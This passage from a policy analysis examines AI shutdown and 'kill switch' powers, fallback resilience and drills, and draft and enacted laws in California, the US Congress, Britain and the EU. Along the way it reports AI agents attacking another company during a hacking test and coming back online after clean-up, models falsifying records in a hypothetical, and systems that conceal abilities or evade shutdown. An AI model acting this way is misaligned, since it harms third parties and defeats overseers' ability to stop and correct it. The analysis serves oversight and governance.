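If an AI system controls a fleet of robots that only software can stop, it can keep them running by taking over that software. But if the robots' hardware regularly needed a cryptographic code to keep running, like the chips that Nitzberg suggested, people could stop the robots by withholding the code. Power station operators could keep a physical shutdown that nobody can bypass over a network, and require two people to authorise a restart in person. These measures rely on physical and mathematical limits, so nobody has to outwit a system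 that may be cleverer than they are.

Gruetzemacher considers this politically easier than slowing AI development. He is probably right about each measure on its own, since few people would oppose a manual switch. The whole programme would be much harder. It needs an exhaustive list of the conditions that keep recovery possible, and he admits it is unclear who could manage it. An adversary would need to find only one route the list had missed, or persuade one person who has a code. The measures are still useful because they force the adversary to rely on methods that could fail.

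### A switch nobody can afford to use

Gruetzemacher's other kind of resilience would help society survive its own emergency measures. Officials are more likely to order a shutdown if they know people will still have food, medicine and heat.

Suppose officials suspect that a widely used AI system is about to do $1 trillion of damage, and shutting it down would cost $100 billion. On expected cost alone, the shutdown is worthwhile only if the suspicion has at least a 10% chance of being right. If services had fallbacks that cut the cost of a shutdown by 80%, a 2% chance would be enough. In the earlier example, an alarm that had passed one check had a 4.5% chance of being real, so officials could act on it if services had fallbacks, but would otherwise have to wait for the second check. If everyone depended on the system so heavily that a shutdown cost more than $1 trillion, shutting it down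 would not be worthwhile even if officials were certain of the danger.

Dependence on AI tends to grow unless somebody works against it. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving people fewer opportunities to intervene in time or reverse course. They compare this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. AI also depends on electricity from grids that it increasingly helps to run. Cutting power to stop an AI system could therefore disable a tool that operators need to restore power. Pendleton and colleagues want safeguards now, before changing course becomes too expensive.

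McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, advises businesses to plan for a compulsory shutdown of AI tools they use every day. Bruce (2026), in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, reports that health systems now design the kill switch for an AI tool before launching it. This is a good time to do it because staff still remember how to work without the tool.

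### Could essential services run without AI?

One proposed test is whether an institution could run for 72 hours without AI, under stress, this week. "This week" rules out plans that depend on first hiring people or finding old manuals. To pass, an institution would need clear triggers for turning the AI off, and someone on every shift who could do so without waiting for a specialist. It would also need a target time for staff to take manual control of the work.

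In a chemical plant, for example, stopping safely is easier than carrying on without AI. Many plants have independent safety equipment that halts a process within seconds if the pressure gets too high, whatever the other software is doing. But operators who have spent three years following an AI system's suggestions might need hours to work out the normal settings for running the plant by hand.

Governments already ask infrastructure operators to prepare for much longer than 72 hours, but as a defence against hackers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) encourages operators to be able to isolate vital systems from all other networks for three months while maintaining critical services. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wants operators to plan for isolation lasting "weeks to months", according to Cybersecurity Dive. An isolation drill tests whether a power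 company can manage without its AI only if the AI runs outside the isolated network, such as in a distant data centre. An AI on the company's own isolated machines would keep working during the drill.

A more detailed guide from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) describes a fictional electricity transmission company that isolates itself in five steps. It blocks remote workers, then remote access from its own premises, then all links between its control systems and other systems, such as office systems. It then cuts its less important links to other control systems, and finally everything else. The company sets the trigger for each step in advance and keeps a paper copy of the plan. The guide recommends testing all vital systems together, because testing only some can miss dependencies between them. It also warns that isolated systems miss security updates, and that staff who carry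 data in on memory sticks could also bring in malware. Operators could withdraw AI in similar steps, moving it from acting to advising before turning it off.

Another proposal would have regulators require providers of widely used AI to keep a tested fallback, much as hospitals need backup power. The economic argument is that a provider earns the revenue from its service but bears only part of the harm if a dangerous system stays on or a sudden shutdown hurts customers. This is persuasive for services that lives depend on, but much less so for a homework chatbot, where an outage is only a nuisance.

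Skilled people may be the hardest part of a fallback plan to keep. *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (Price, 2026) gives the example of COBOL, an old programming language that many government systems still use but few programmers learn. When 24 million Americans lost their jobs at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, states had to call programmers out of retirement to keep unemployment benefits running. Price proposes a reserve of critical workers, with programmes to train them and maintain their skills. Recruitment could be difficult, because people don't want to spend years training for a career that they expect AI to end. They may be wrong to expect that. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, and Price notes that this advice still looks premature a decade later.

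Drills in working without AI may cost less than people expect. A hospital network that spends $2 billion a year would lose about $1.1 million if it ran without AI for two days at 10% lower productivity. Keeping extra staff and a second system all year would probably cost far more, and a competitor that skipped both could charge less. But drills can endanger patients, so hospitals would have to start with simulations and drills during quiet periods, even though these reveal less.

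### A hospital network loses its model for three days

Suppose five hospitals use one model to pick out urgent scans, check drug doses and draft patients' records. At 6am on a Monday, the developer switches the model off everywhere because some copies have been falsifying records.

The duty manager declares an outage without waiting for the network's executives. Pharmacists check doses against printed tables, and laboratory staff phone doctors with urgent results. The network's 20 radiologists normally read 60 scans each a day with the model's help, just enough for the 1,200 that arrive. Without it they read 45 each, so the backlog grows by 300 scans a day. The network can postpone routine scans, but the model used to sort them, so somebody now has to decide which ones are routine. Nearby hospitals would usually take some patients, but they may have lost the same model.

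After three days, 900 scans are waiting. If the radiologists then work 10% faster than usual, they reduce the backlog by 120 scans a day and catch up in seven and a half days. An older model could help, but the network shouldn't use it until the developer has confirmed that it does not share the fault. If it is available from the second day and lets each radiologist read 54 scans a day, the backlog reaches only 540, which takes four and a half days to clear.

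On Wednesday, staff start checking the records that the model wrote. On Thursday, the repaired model returns, but only to give advice. For all this to work, the network must already have had:

- an inventory of every task that uses the model, including tasks inside software from other companies;
- a manager on every shift with the authority to switch to manual work;
- enough staff who have practised without the model in the past year;
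- printed dose tables, procedures and phone numbers;
- an older model that it has tested on its own work, and a contract that keeps it available;
- records that mark which entries the model wrote, and backups from before the falsification began;
- a written test that the repaired model must pass before it can act again.

Some of this is ordinary preparation for a cyberattack. The American Hospital Association (2026) reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recommends documenting systems, backing up critical files and practising the move to manual systems. The older model and the marked records are specific to AI, so a hospital that had prepared only for cyberattacks might have neither.

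### What has anyone practised?

Officials have mostly practised for such a crisis by discussing what they would do. In the four RAND simulations that Smith and colleagues report, players acted as the cabinet-level committee that advises the president on national security. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*, players represented American agencies and had to interpret ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company. Such exercises can test whether people would reach a decision in time, but not whether anyone could carry it out.

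CISA has tested detection and containment more realistically, though only against a simulated cyberattack. When its staff broke into two organisations, a water facility quickly isolated them, but a government organisation failed to act on its own security alerts (Starks, 2026, *Water sector passes, government sector fails*). Operators may now get less of this kind of help because CISA is ending six free cybersecurity assessments, a decision one industry representative blamed on severe budget cuts (Geller, 2026, *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*).

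AI companies have some experience with rollback. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users too much, and restored an earlier version within days. The rollback was easy because the earlier version was safe and customers could tolerate the change. Rolling back a model that controlled equipment or had altered records would be much harder.

There has been less practice at working without AI. GovEvents' *Operational Resilience Series* advertised a three-hour online exercise for June 2026 about maintaining a minimum level of service when AI tools fail. That is a useful start, but it is too short to show whether a night shift could manage without AI for three days. By contrast, the US Army brought 14 technology executives to the Pentagon in April 2026 for an exercise meant to speed up the use of AI agents in cyber defence (U.S. Army, *Army convenes industry leaders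 for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, 2026).

Removing hidden copies of an AI and restarting data centres in a safe mode designed for AI incidents are still proposals. National plans are at an early stage too. CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, called the US government's AI Action Plan a "high-level blueprint" that left open who had the authority to act. China issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), but this doesn't show that anyone has rehearsed the response.

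## What shutdown powers have American and British lawmakers written?

Since 2024, lawmakers in California, Washington and London have drafted rules for when a company refuses to switch off its own model, a situation that plans and drills do not settle. Some would make a company keep the ability to stop its AI, and others would let an official order the company to stop it. None of these shutdown rules was in force by early December 2026, and several might not have covered that year's escapes.

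### California's first attempt

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in August 2024. It covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost more than $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant stopping the training, as well as the model and any modified versions that the developer controlled. The developer had no duty to stop copies that others had downloaded, and would have had no way to do so.

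The bill put a similar duty on companies that rent out large computing clusters. These companies had to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using, but only if the customer was using enough computing power to train a covered model. An agent that runs a finished model needs far less computing power.

SB 1047 gave no official the power to order a full shutdown. Developers had to write down the conditions under which they would carry one out, and consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure. The state's Attorney General could sue a company that broke the rules and caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones, so a first violation involving a model trained with $100 million of computing could have cost the company $10 million.

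Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that this could give the public a false sense of security. His objection is a good one if the worry is criminals using a small specialised model, but it is weaker for loss of control, because the models best able to break out of a test have mostly been the biggest.

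Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53. It revived SB 1047's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, but not its shutdown duty. SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), a developer has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent. The law exempts these reports from public records requests and leaves enforcement to the Attorney General, who can seek up to $1 million per violation.

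SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer counts if it is meant to get around controls or monitoring, happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Under this definition, OpenAI may well have had no duty to report the July attack on Hugging Face.

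### The AI Kill Switch Act

H.R. 9917, the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would go much further. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, cites that attack as a reason for the bill. But the bill's text is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, which may explain why the bill fits the attack so badly.

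The bill would give the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the cybersecurity agency CISA, 90 days to write rules for the largest AI companies. Each company would have to be able to stop running a model, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the model down. Unlike SB 1047, the bill doesn't explicitly mention training, although the agent that got online in September 2026 was in a training run. "Shut down" probably covers training too, but a company could dispute that.

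The Secretary would also have to consider requiring gentler measures, but would not have to adopt them. Companies could use these measures when there was evidence of a credible risk. They include slowing a model down, limiting its computing power, disabling one of its abilities, and moving the work that depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version (rollback).

#### Which companies and models?

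The bill applies to systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at the "prevailing market price". If this means the current price and not the price at the time of training, an unchanged model could stop being covered as prices fall. For example, if its training used $150 million of computing and cloud prices fell by 20% a year, the same computing would cost $96 million after two years. The Secretary would update the definitions every year and could correct this.

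A company must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue, and must offer the technology to others through a hosted service or something similar. These tests keep small firms out, but they also leave out:

- a new company in its first year of sales, however capable its model;
- a developer that publishes its weights for download and sells nothing;
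- a company that uses its models only for its own work.

The bill is less clear about whether it covers the unreleased models of a company like OpenAI, which sells some models and keeps others to itself. Each part of the definition refers to "such technology", which suggests that each model is judged separately and that an unreleased one falls outside the law. But the shutdown duty applies to "a covered technology of such covered entity", and an unreleased model can meet the computing test. A court could decide that because OpenAI's public models bring it under the law, the duty extends to all its large models. Congress shouldn't leave this to a court, because an internal research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

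#### What would trigger an order?

The Secretary could order a company to act only after determining that a "covered incident has occurred". The bill recognises four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from monitoring or a shutdown mechanism;
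- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only one of these requires anyone to suffer harm, so the government could act before a disaster, for example if an agent disabled its own off switch. The fourth kind is extremely broad. It includes a system that disobeys instructions in any "high-stakes context", which might cover the coding agent that wiped a company's database. The main protection against overreaction is that the Secretary's order must be proportionate.

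But the bill allows an emergency order only after something has gone wrong, and some supporters describe it as if it allowed earlier action. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, said it would let the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". In the text, credible risk is not a ground for an emergency order and appears only among the measures the Secretary must consider when writing the rules.

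The sponsors' other example has the same problem. Lieu's office says that two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, were so good at hacking that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly" use an export law to shut them down. This is the clearest case of the American government stopping an AI model, and the reason was what the models could do. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, dangerous ability alone is not a covered incident. If the Secretary had relied on the new power, the models could have stayed online until one of them did something that counted as a covered incident.

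This is a serious weakness in a bill about irreversible harm. A system that behaves well until it predicts that it can defeat its overseers might cause no incident before it is too late to give an order. The bill would work much better against systems that cause incidents while they can still be stopped, which are the only kind anyone has seen so far.

#### Would the July attack have counted?

Nobody died in the July attack, the reported damage was far below $100 million, and OpenAI reported no interference with a shutdown. The attack best fits a loss-of-control scenario, because OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack another company. OpenAI could reply that it intended the agents' goal, getting the right answers to a test, but not their methods.

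The larger obstacle is that a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a hacking test. The government's lawyers could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which Hugging Face's servers were not. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that the bill doesn't set that condition for "other structured testing". The government's reading is more sensible, because the exception is presumably meant to let companies provoke bad behaviour safely. But the same doubt would arise over the cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security exercises. Congress could remove the doubt by excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test.

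Even if the attack had counted, an emergency order would have achieved little. OpenAI began ending the test runs on July 19, the day before it recognized their connection to Hugging Face, so there was almost nothing left to stop by the time anyone could have told the Secretary.

The bill's reporting rule might have helped more. It would require a company to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. One team at OpenAI noticed some of the agents' behaviour in late May, when at least some of the agents were in training and not in a test. It is doubtful that the team would have recognised this as an incident, but if it had, a report would have been due around mid-June, nearly a month before the agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers.

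#### Orders, appeals and fines

Before giving an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would then have to carry out the order, preserve the model's weights and records of its activity, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or the system's own data.

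Preserving the weights keeps evidence for investigators and lets the company restart the model if the alarm was false. It also means the order stops the computation without deleting the model. That seems right for most incidents, but the company would have to protect a dangerous file for as long as the investigation lasted.

A company that objected would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary, who had issued the order, to reconsider it. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force in the meantime, which could be a week. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

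Keeping the order in force is reasonable, because an agent that copies itself every ten minutes could make many more copies before a hearing. But the bill sets no deadline for the court, no expiry date for the order and no test that a company must pass before restarting its model, so a mistaken order could last for months.

The maximum fine is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that only just meets the revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day from its AI, so it could not afford to disobey for long. But a company with more than $7.3 billion a year in AI revenue would take in more each day than the largest possible fine. Against such a company, the Attorney General's power to seek a court order could matter more than the fine.

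CISA would have to define which models the law covers, write the shutdown rules, investigate incidents and verify that companies had obeyed, all while it is ending some of its free services to infrastructure operators. If it couldn't do this work quickly, the 90-day deadlines would have little effect.

Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. That support is impressive, but it is weaker evidence of whether voters want the Secretary of Homeland Security to control that capability, or would accept losing a service they rely on.

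The House referred the bill to committee. It will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both chambers pass it and the president signs it first. Other AI bills in the same Congress include S. 5417 in the Senate, one from Representative Kean, and one associated with Sanders and Casar.

### California tries again

In September 2026 Newsom issued executive order N-9-26, which convened a group of experts to recommend changes to California's AI laws. He asked them to explore how companies and the state could make sure someone can shut down a dangerous model before it does more harm. He also told state agencies to speed up their work on two new laws on independent checks of AI systems. One sets up a framework for organisations that verify the safety of models, and the other creates a register of AI auditors.

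The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18. It recommends that the state require companies to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Newsom had vetoed a bill two years earlier that would have required only the first of these measures.

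Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the state would use its power when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. The company's staff, who know the system best, would therefore make the first decision. But a company that spends two days investigating has not clearly refused. If legislators adopt this approach, they should set a deadline after which delay counts as refusal, and make it shorter for faster-moving incidents.

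The report also recommends cutting the time for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours. This would be an improvement for incidents a company already knows about, but it would not have helped OpenAI notice sooner what its agents were doing, which took weeks.

California would also make safety checks more independent, possibly by having state officials assign auditors to AI companies, which now choose and pay their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. An auditor who depends on a company for future work may hesitate to report that the company's off switch doesn't work.

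The most unusual recommendation is a power to cap recursive self-improvement. Unlike a shutdown order, a cap would apply before anything had gone wrong. But if a law covered only models that AI had designed "without human input", the wording Newsom's office uses, a company could probably avoid it by having one employee approve each new design. Another recommendation would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The state could instead base a cap on that amount, which is easier to measure than the importance of a person's contribution.

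California has an advantage over most governments because OpenAI and Anthropic are both based there. A state official could give either company an order directly, wherever its data centres were. In the week the report appeared, Attorney General Rob Bonta also sued OpenAI over cyberattacks that its agents had carried out. Such a lawsuit could make companies more careful, but it is far too slow to stop an agent that is still running.

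None of the report's recommendations had become law by early December. Legislators could introduce new bills starting December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law".

### Britain's last-resort clause

In Britain, campaigners and legislators tried to add a shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in Parliament and is meant to protect services such as health, energy and drinking water. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a new clause, NC12, in *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026). His 11 co-sponsors came from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, along with one independent.

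NC12 would not have created the power directly. It would have let the government write regulations giving a minister, the Secretary of State, "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or AI systems. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that three things were true:

- something had compromised the security or operation of an important computer system;
- an AI system had caused or contributed to this;
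- the compromise carried a reasonable likelihood of a catastrophe, such as large-scale disruption to essential services or severe harm to human life.

The British trigger is better suited to irreversible harm than the American one, because the minister can act on a likely catastrophe once the first damage appears. It also excludes small incidents that the American bill might cover. But the minister would have to wait until an AI system had compromised something, so a worrying test result would not be enough.

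NC12 is strongest on preparation. Its regulations would have to make data centre operators install the necessary equipment, keep a secure channel open to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, an operator could not restart until it had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another. OpenAI's July clean-up shows why such a review is worth requiring, because agents got back online the same day.

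The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of giving a shutdown order and try to arrange a debate in both Houses. An operator could apply to the High Court if officials used separate enforcement powers, such as closing premises because they suspected an offence. The clause creates no such right against the shutdown order itself, so an operator would have to rely on the ordinary right to challenge ministers' decisions in court.

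The enforcement rules have a similar gap. NC12 does not itself make it an offence to ignore a shutdown order, though the regulations could. An operator would commit an offence by breaking the rules on preparation, such as by failing to hold drills, but NC12 sets no penalty for that offence.

### What changed in the Lords

UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* reached the House of Lords on June 17. The Commons had passed it without NC12, so Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron proposed a revised version of NC12, which appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), published in August.

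Their version extended the duties from data centre operators to companies that deploy AI on a large scale. It also set a maximum penalty of two years in prison, a fine or both. Unlike a corporate fine, prison could worry an executive whose company earns billions.

The broader definition in the Lords version may matter more. NC12 covered only AI systems available to many people in Britain or to providers of essential services, so it would not have covered an unreleased research model, even one that had attacked a hospital. The Lords version also covered any AI "operating from data centres". A minister still could not have ordered a company to shut down just an unreleased model, because that part of the power applied only to widely deployed systems, but could have shut down the data centre running it.

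The Lords version also contained a drafting mistake. The new paragraph on prison terms raised the numbers of the later paragraphs by one, but nobody updated the references between them. As a result, the right to go to the High Court applied when officials used the "powers" in a paragraph that contained only criminal penalties. Parliament could have fixed this easily, but in a real emergency the mistake would have given lawyers grounds for dispute.

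Kidron also proposed a stricter clause, based on the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It would bar the sale of an AI product in Britain until the AI Security Institute had confirmed that the product was incapable of doing certain things. These included evading human oversight or shutdown, copying itself in ways that put data at risk, and substantially speeding up sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure.

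This is a true irreversibility threshold, since it would apply before release and would not depend on the developer's safeguards. It would also be very hard to satisfy, because tests can miss hidden abilities. OpenAI's results suggest that GPT-6 Astra would not meet its requirement on cyberattacks. The clause might have left Britain without the strongest models while its attackers used them. It covered only "relevant digital services", and Kidron had to propose another amendment to find out whether that term included chatbots.

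### Why ministers said no

On September 11, 2026, the Cabinet Office rejected the idea of a last-resort power, arguing that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*). It reasoned that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if people could still use it elsewhere, or if somebody abroad developed a similar one, according to *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), Slashdot's repost of a BBC report.

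Britain has only a small share of the world's AI computing power, which is a strong argument against relying on a British shutdown power to stop a global threat. If an agent were attacking British hospitals from machines in Texas, a British minister could not shut those machines down.

The government's argument is much weaker against the clause that Sobel had written. A minister could stop dangerous systems running in British data centres. Others would be part of the software in British hospitals and power companies, and switching them off there would protect people in Britain even if the same model kept running abroad. A country still needs the power to shut down systems within its borders, even if it can't stop every dangerous system elsewhere. Every country could also use the government's argument to leave the problem to the others.

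Ministers left open the possibility of some new powers. Kanishka Narayan (2026), the AI minister, told a parliamentary committee on September 23 that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". By October 12 he had gone further, saying in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament, that the government was considering how the cyber bill could address loss of control. He mentioned reporting near misses, reducing AI risks that several organisations share, and learning from incidents.

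Officials also began planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warned that such an incident could develop faster and spread more widely than the incidents governments are designed to handle. This warning is in tension with the refusal a month earlier. Without a legal power, a response team could investigate, advise and ask for help, but it would depend on companies agreeing to switch their systems off.

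On October 19 the government proposed its own amendment to the cyber bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it was meant to help officials understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) presents it as a much bigger step that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and impose sanctions on those that refused. An AI developer could come under the law because an energy company or data centre relied on its model.

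Smith objects that the government introduced the clause too late for proper scrutiny, and that Britain depends on foreign models that companies might withhold. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States. The complaint about scrutiny is fair if Parliament had only a few days to examine such broad powers. Delayed or withheld releases are a real drawback, but most models arrived on time.

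The new clause would help the government find out about dangerous systems. The AI Security Institute's early access to new models had previously depended partly on negotiation, and Narayan told Parliament that the government had worked with developers and American officials to retain it. But neither Smith nor Telecompaper describes a power to order an emergency shutdown. The Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on November 24, and the bill was still going through Parliament four days later, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

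### How far would each power reach?

| | SB 1047, California | SB 53, California | AI Kill Switch Act, US | November report, California | Last-resort clause, Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Models above 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million | Models above 10²⁶ calculations | Models above $100 million in computing, from companies that earn $500 million from them | Large AI systems | Widely available AI; the Lords version adds AI running in data centres |
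| Trigger | Conditions the developer writes | A critical safety incident, for reports only | A covered incident has occurred | An emergency in which the company refuses to act | A compromise involving AI that threatens catastrophe |
| Who orders a shutdown | The developer decides | Nobody | Secretary of Homeland Security | The state | Secretary of State |
| Required actions | Keep the ability to shut down | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent | Keep the ability, obey orders, preserve weights | Prove the ability, obey orders, report within 48 hours | Install equipment, hold drills, review before restart |
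| Maximum penalty | 10% of training cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $2 million a day, or $20 million under the emergency provisions | For a bill to set | None stated in NC12; two years in prison or a fine in the Lords version |
| Review | Courts, if the state sued | Courts, if the state sues | The Secretary, then a federal appeals court | For a bill to set | Report to Parliament; High Court for enforcement action |
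| Status in early December 2026 | Vetoed in September 2024 | In force | Introduced in July 2026; lapses in January 2027 if not enacted | Recommendations only | Ministers refused the idea in September 2026 |

SB 1047 would not have reached the hypothetical agent that a mid-sized firm ran under licence in the colocation centre, because the firm was using too little computing power. The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not reach it either. The firm earns too little for the law to apply, and the model's developer, which might earn enough, has no way to switch off the firm's copy.

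NC12 would not cover it, because the firm had not made its agent available to the public or to essential services. The Lords version would cover it if the data centre were in Britain and the attacks threatened large-scale disruption. But the minister's only direct option would be to shut down the whole data centre, including every other customer's machines.

Lawmakers could avoid this by giving the duty to whoever controls the machines and letting officials name particular servers in an order. The data centre operator in that example needed only a few minutes to switch off the agent, but none of these texts clearly lets an official order the operator to do that without closing the whole site.

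## How do the EU, Asian governments and international agreements treat irreversible harm?

The European Union has already enacted some measures that American and British lawmakers are still drafting. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires certain systems to have a stop function and lets officials take a general-purpose model off the market. It also uses the word "irreversible" in a rule with legal consequences, which is unusual in AI law. China and South Korea have their own rules, and in late 2026 the White House and the British government each promoted a set of principles.

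### Europe's stop button

The stop function applies to "high-risk" systems, which the Act defines mainly by their use. Examples include AI that screens job applicants and AI safety components in the supply of water, gas or electricity. Whoever oversees such a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to "a halt in a safe state", according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. They must also be able to override or reverse its output.

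Article 14's term "safe state" means that being able to cut the power isn't enough. If software controls the pumps in a waterworks, shutting it off at the wrong moment could leave the pressure rising. A safe halt might mean holding the pumps steady while an engineer takes over. But Article 14 doesn't require the work to continue after the halt, and Article 15 lists backup or fail-safe plans as one way to make a system robust but doesn't require them. A waterworks could therefore have a working stop button but nobody on shift who can run the pumps by hand.

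The button also stops only one customer's system, not the underlying model on its developer's servers or copies elsewhere. That is enough for the ordinary failures the article is meant to address.

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier, as the law firm Cooley reports. According to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*, systems built into regulated products now have until August 2, 2028, and stand-alone systems until December 2, 2027, so the waterworks has 16 more months to comply.

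The official reason for the delay is that technical standards and support were not ready. This is reasonable, because it is hard to certify a stop function against a standard that doesn't exist. But the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) mostly exempts systems that were on the market before the high-risk rules begin, unless their makers significantly change the design. The delay therefore allows more systems to enter service that may never be required to have a stop button.

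### When is a disruption irreversible?

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. The maker of a high-risk system normally has 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it, but only 10 days if someone has died and two days for an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

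The AI Act's definition requires a disruption to be both serious and irreversible, whereas the Rio Declaration covered threats of serious *or* irreversible damage. If an AI system cut off a city's water for three days before engineers restored it, the disruption would be serious, but most people wouldn't call it irreversible, so the two-day rule probably wouldn't apply. If residents became badly ill, the incident would count as harm to health, which has a longer deadline.

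EU cybersecurity law might require the water company to report the outage within 24 hours anyway. But the report would come from the company, not the AI's maker, which may have sold the same software to fifty other cities.

A looser reading takes time and cost into account, so three days without water might qualify. The Act doesn't settle which reading is right, and a maker that wants more time will prefer the narrow one. Engineers may also need weeks to find out whether damage is permanent, long after the two-day deadline. Lawmakers could fix both problems by covering any disruption that is serious or might prove irreversible.

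### Can Brussels recall a model?

General-purpose models have separate rules, and the strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026.

Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can request that a developer comply with certain duties or reduce a systemic risk. It can also request that the developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, which Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes as the most extreme case. Although these are called requests, a developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue,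 3% is $600 million.

The trigger is broader than the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, because the Commission could act on a dangerous ability that showed up only in tests, before anything had gone wrong. A demand to reduce a systemic risk must follow an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern". The recall power, though harsher, has no such condition and depends only on what is "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect good evidence before it upheld a recall.

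It is less clear what the Commission could achieve. Recall comes from product safety law, where a manufacturer can ask customers to return a product, and it can't work for an open-weight model. A hosted model is easier to withdraw, but taking it off the European market doesn't necessarily end its training or stop the developer from running it privately. The Act's model rules also generally exempt a model that a company uses only for internal processes, as long as it isn't essential to a product and doesn't affect people's rights. The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face might have been exempt until it accessed other people's data.

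The procedure is also slow. Under the European Union's *Article 93*, the Commission may begin with a "structured dialogue", during which the developer can offer to fix the problem. A recital, or explanatory note, also gives developers the procedural rights found in the EU's product safety rules, which normally allow a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts (European Union, 2024). The Commission would need to use the exception for urgent cases, because two weeks is a very long time if an agent is still running. The omnibus expands the enforcement role of the Commission's AI Office, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), but this would help in an emergency only if staff who could invoke the exception were on duty, including at night.

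### What the code of practice adds

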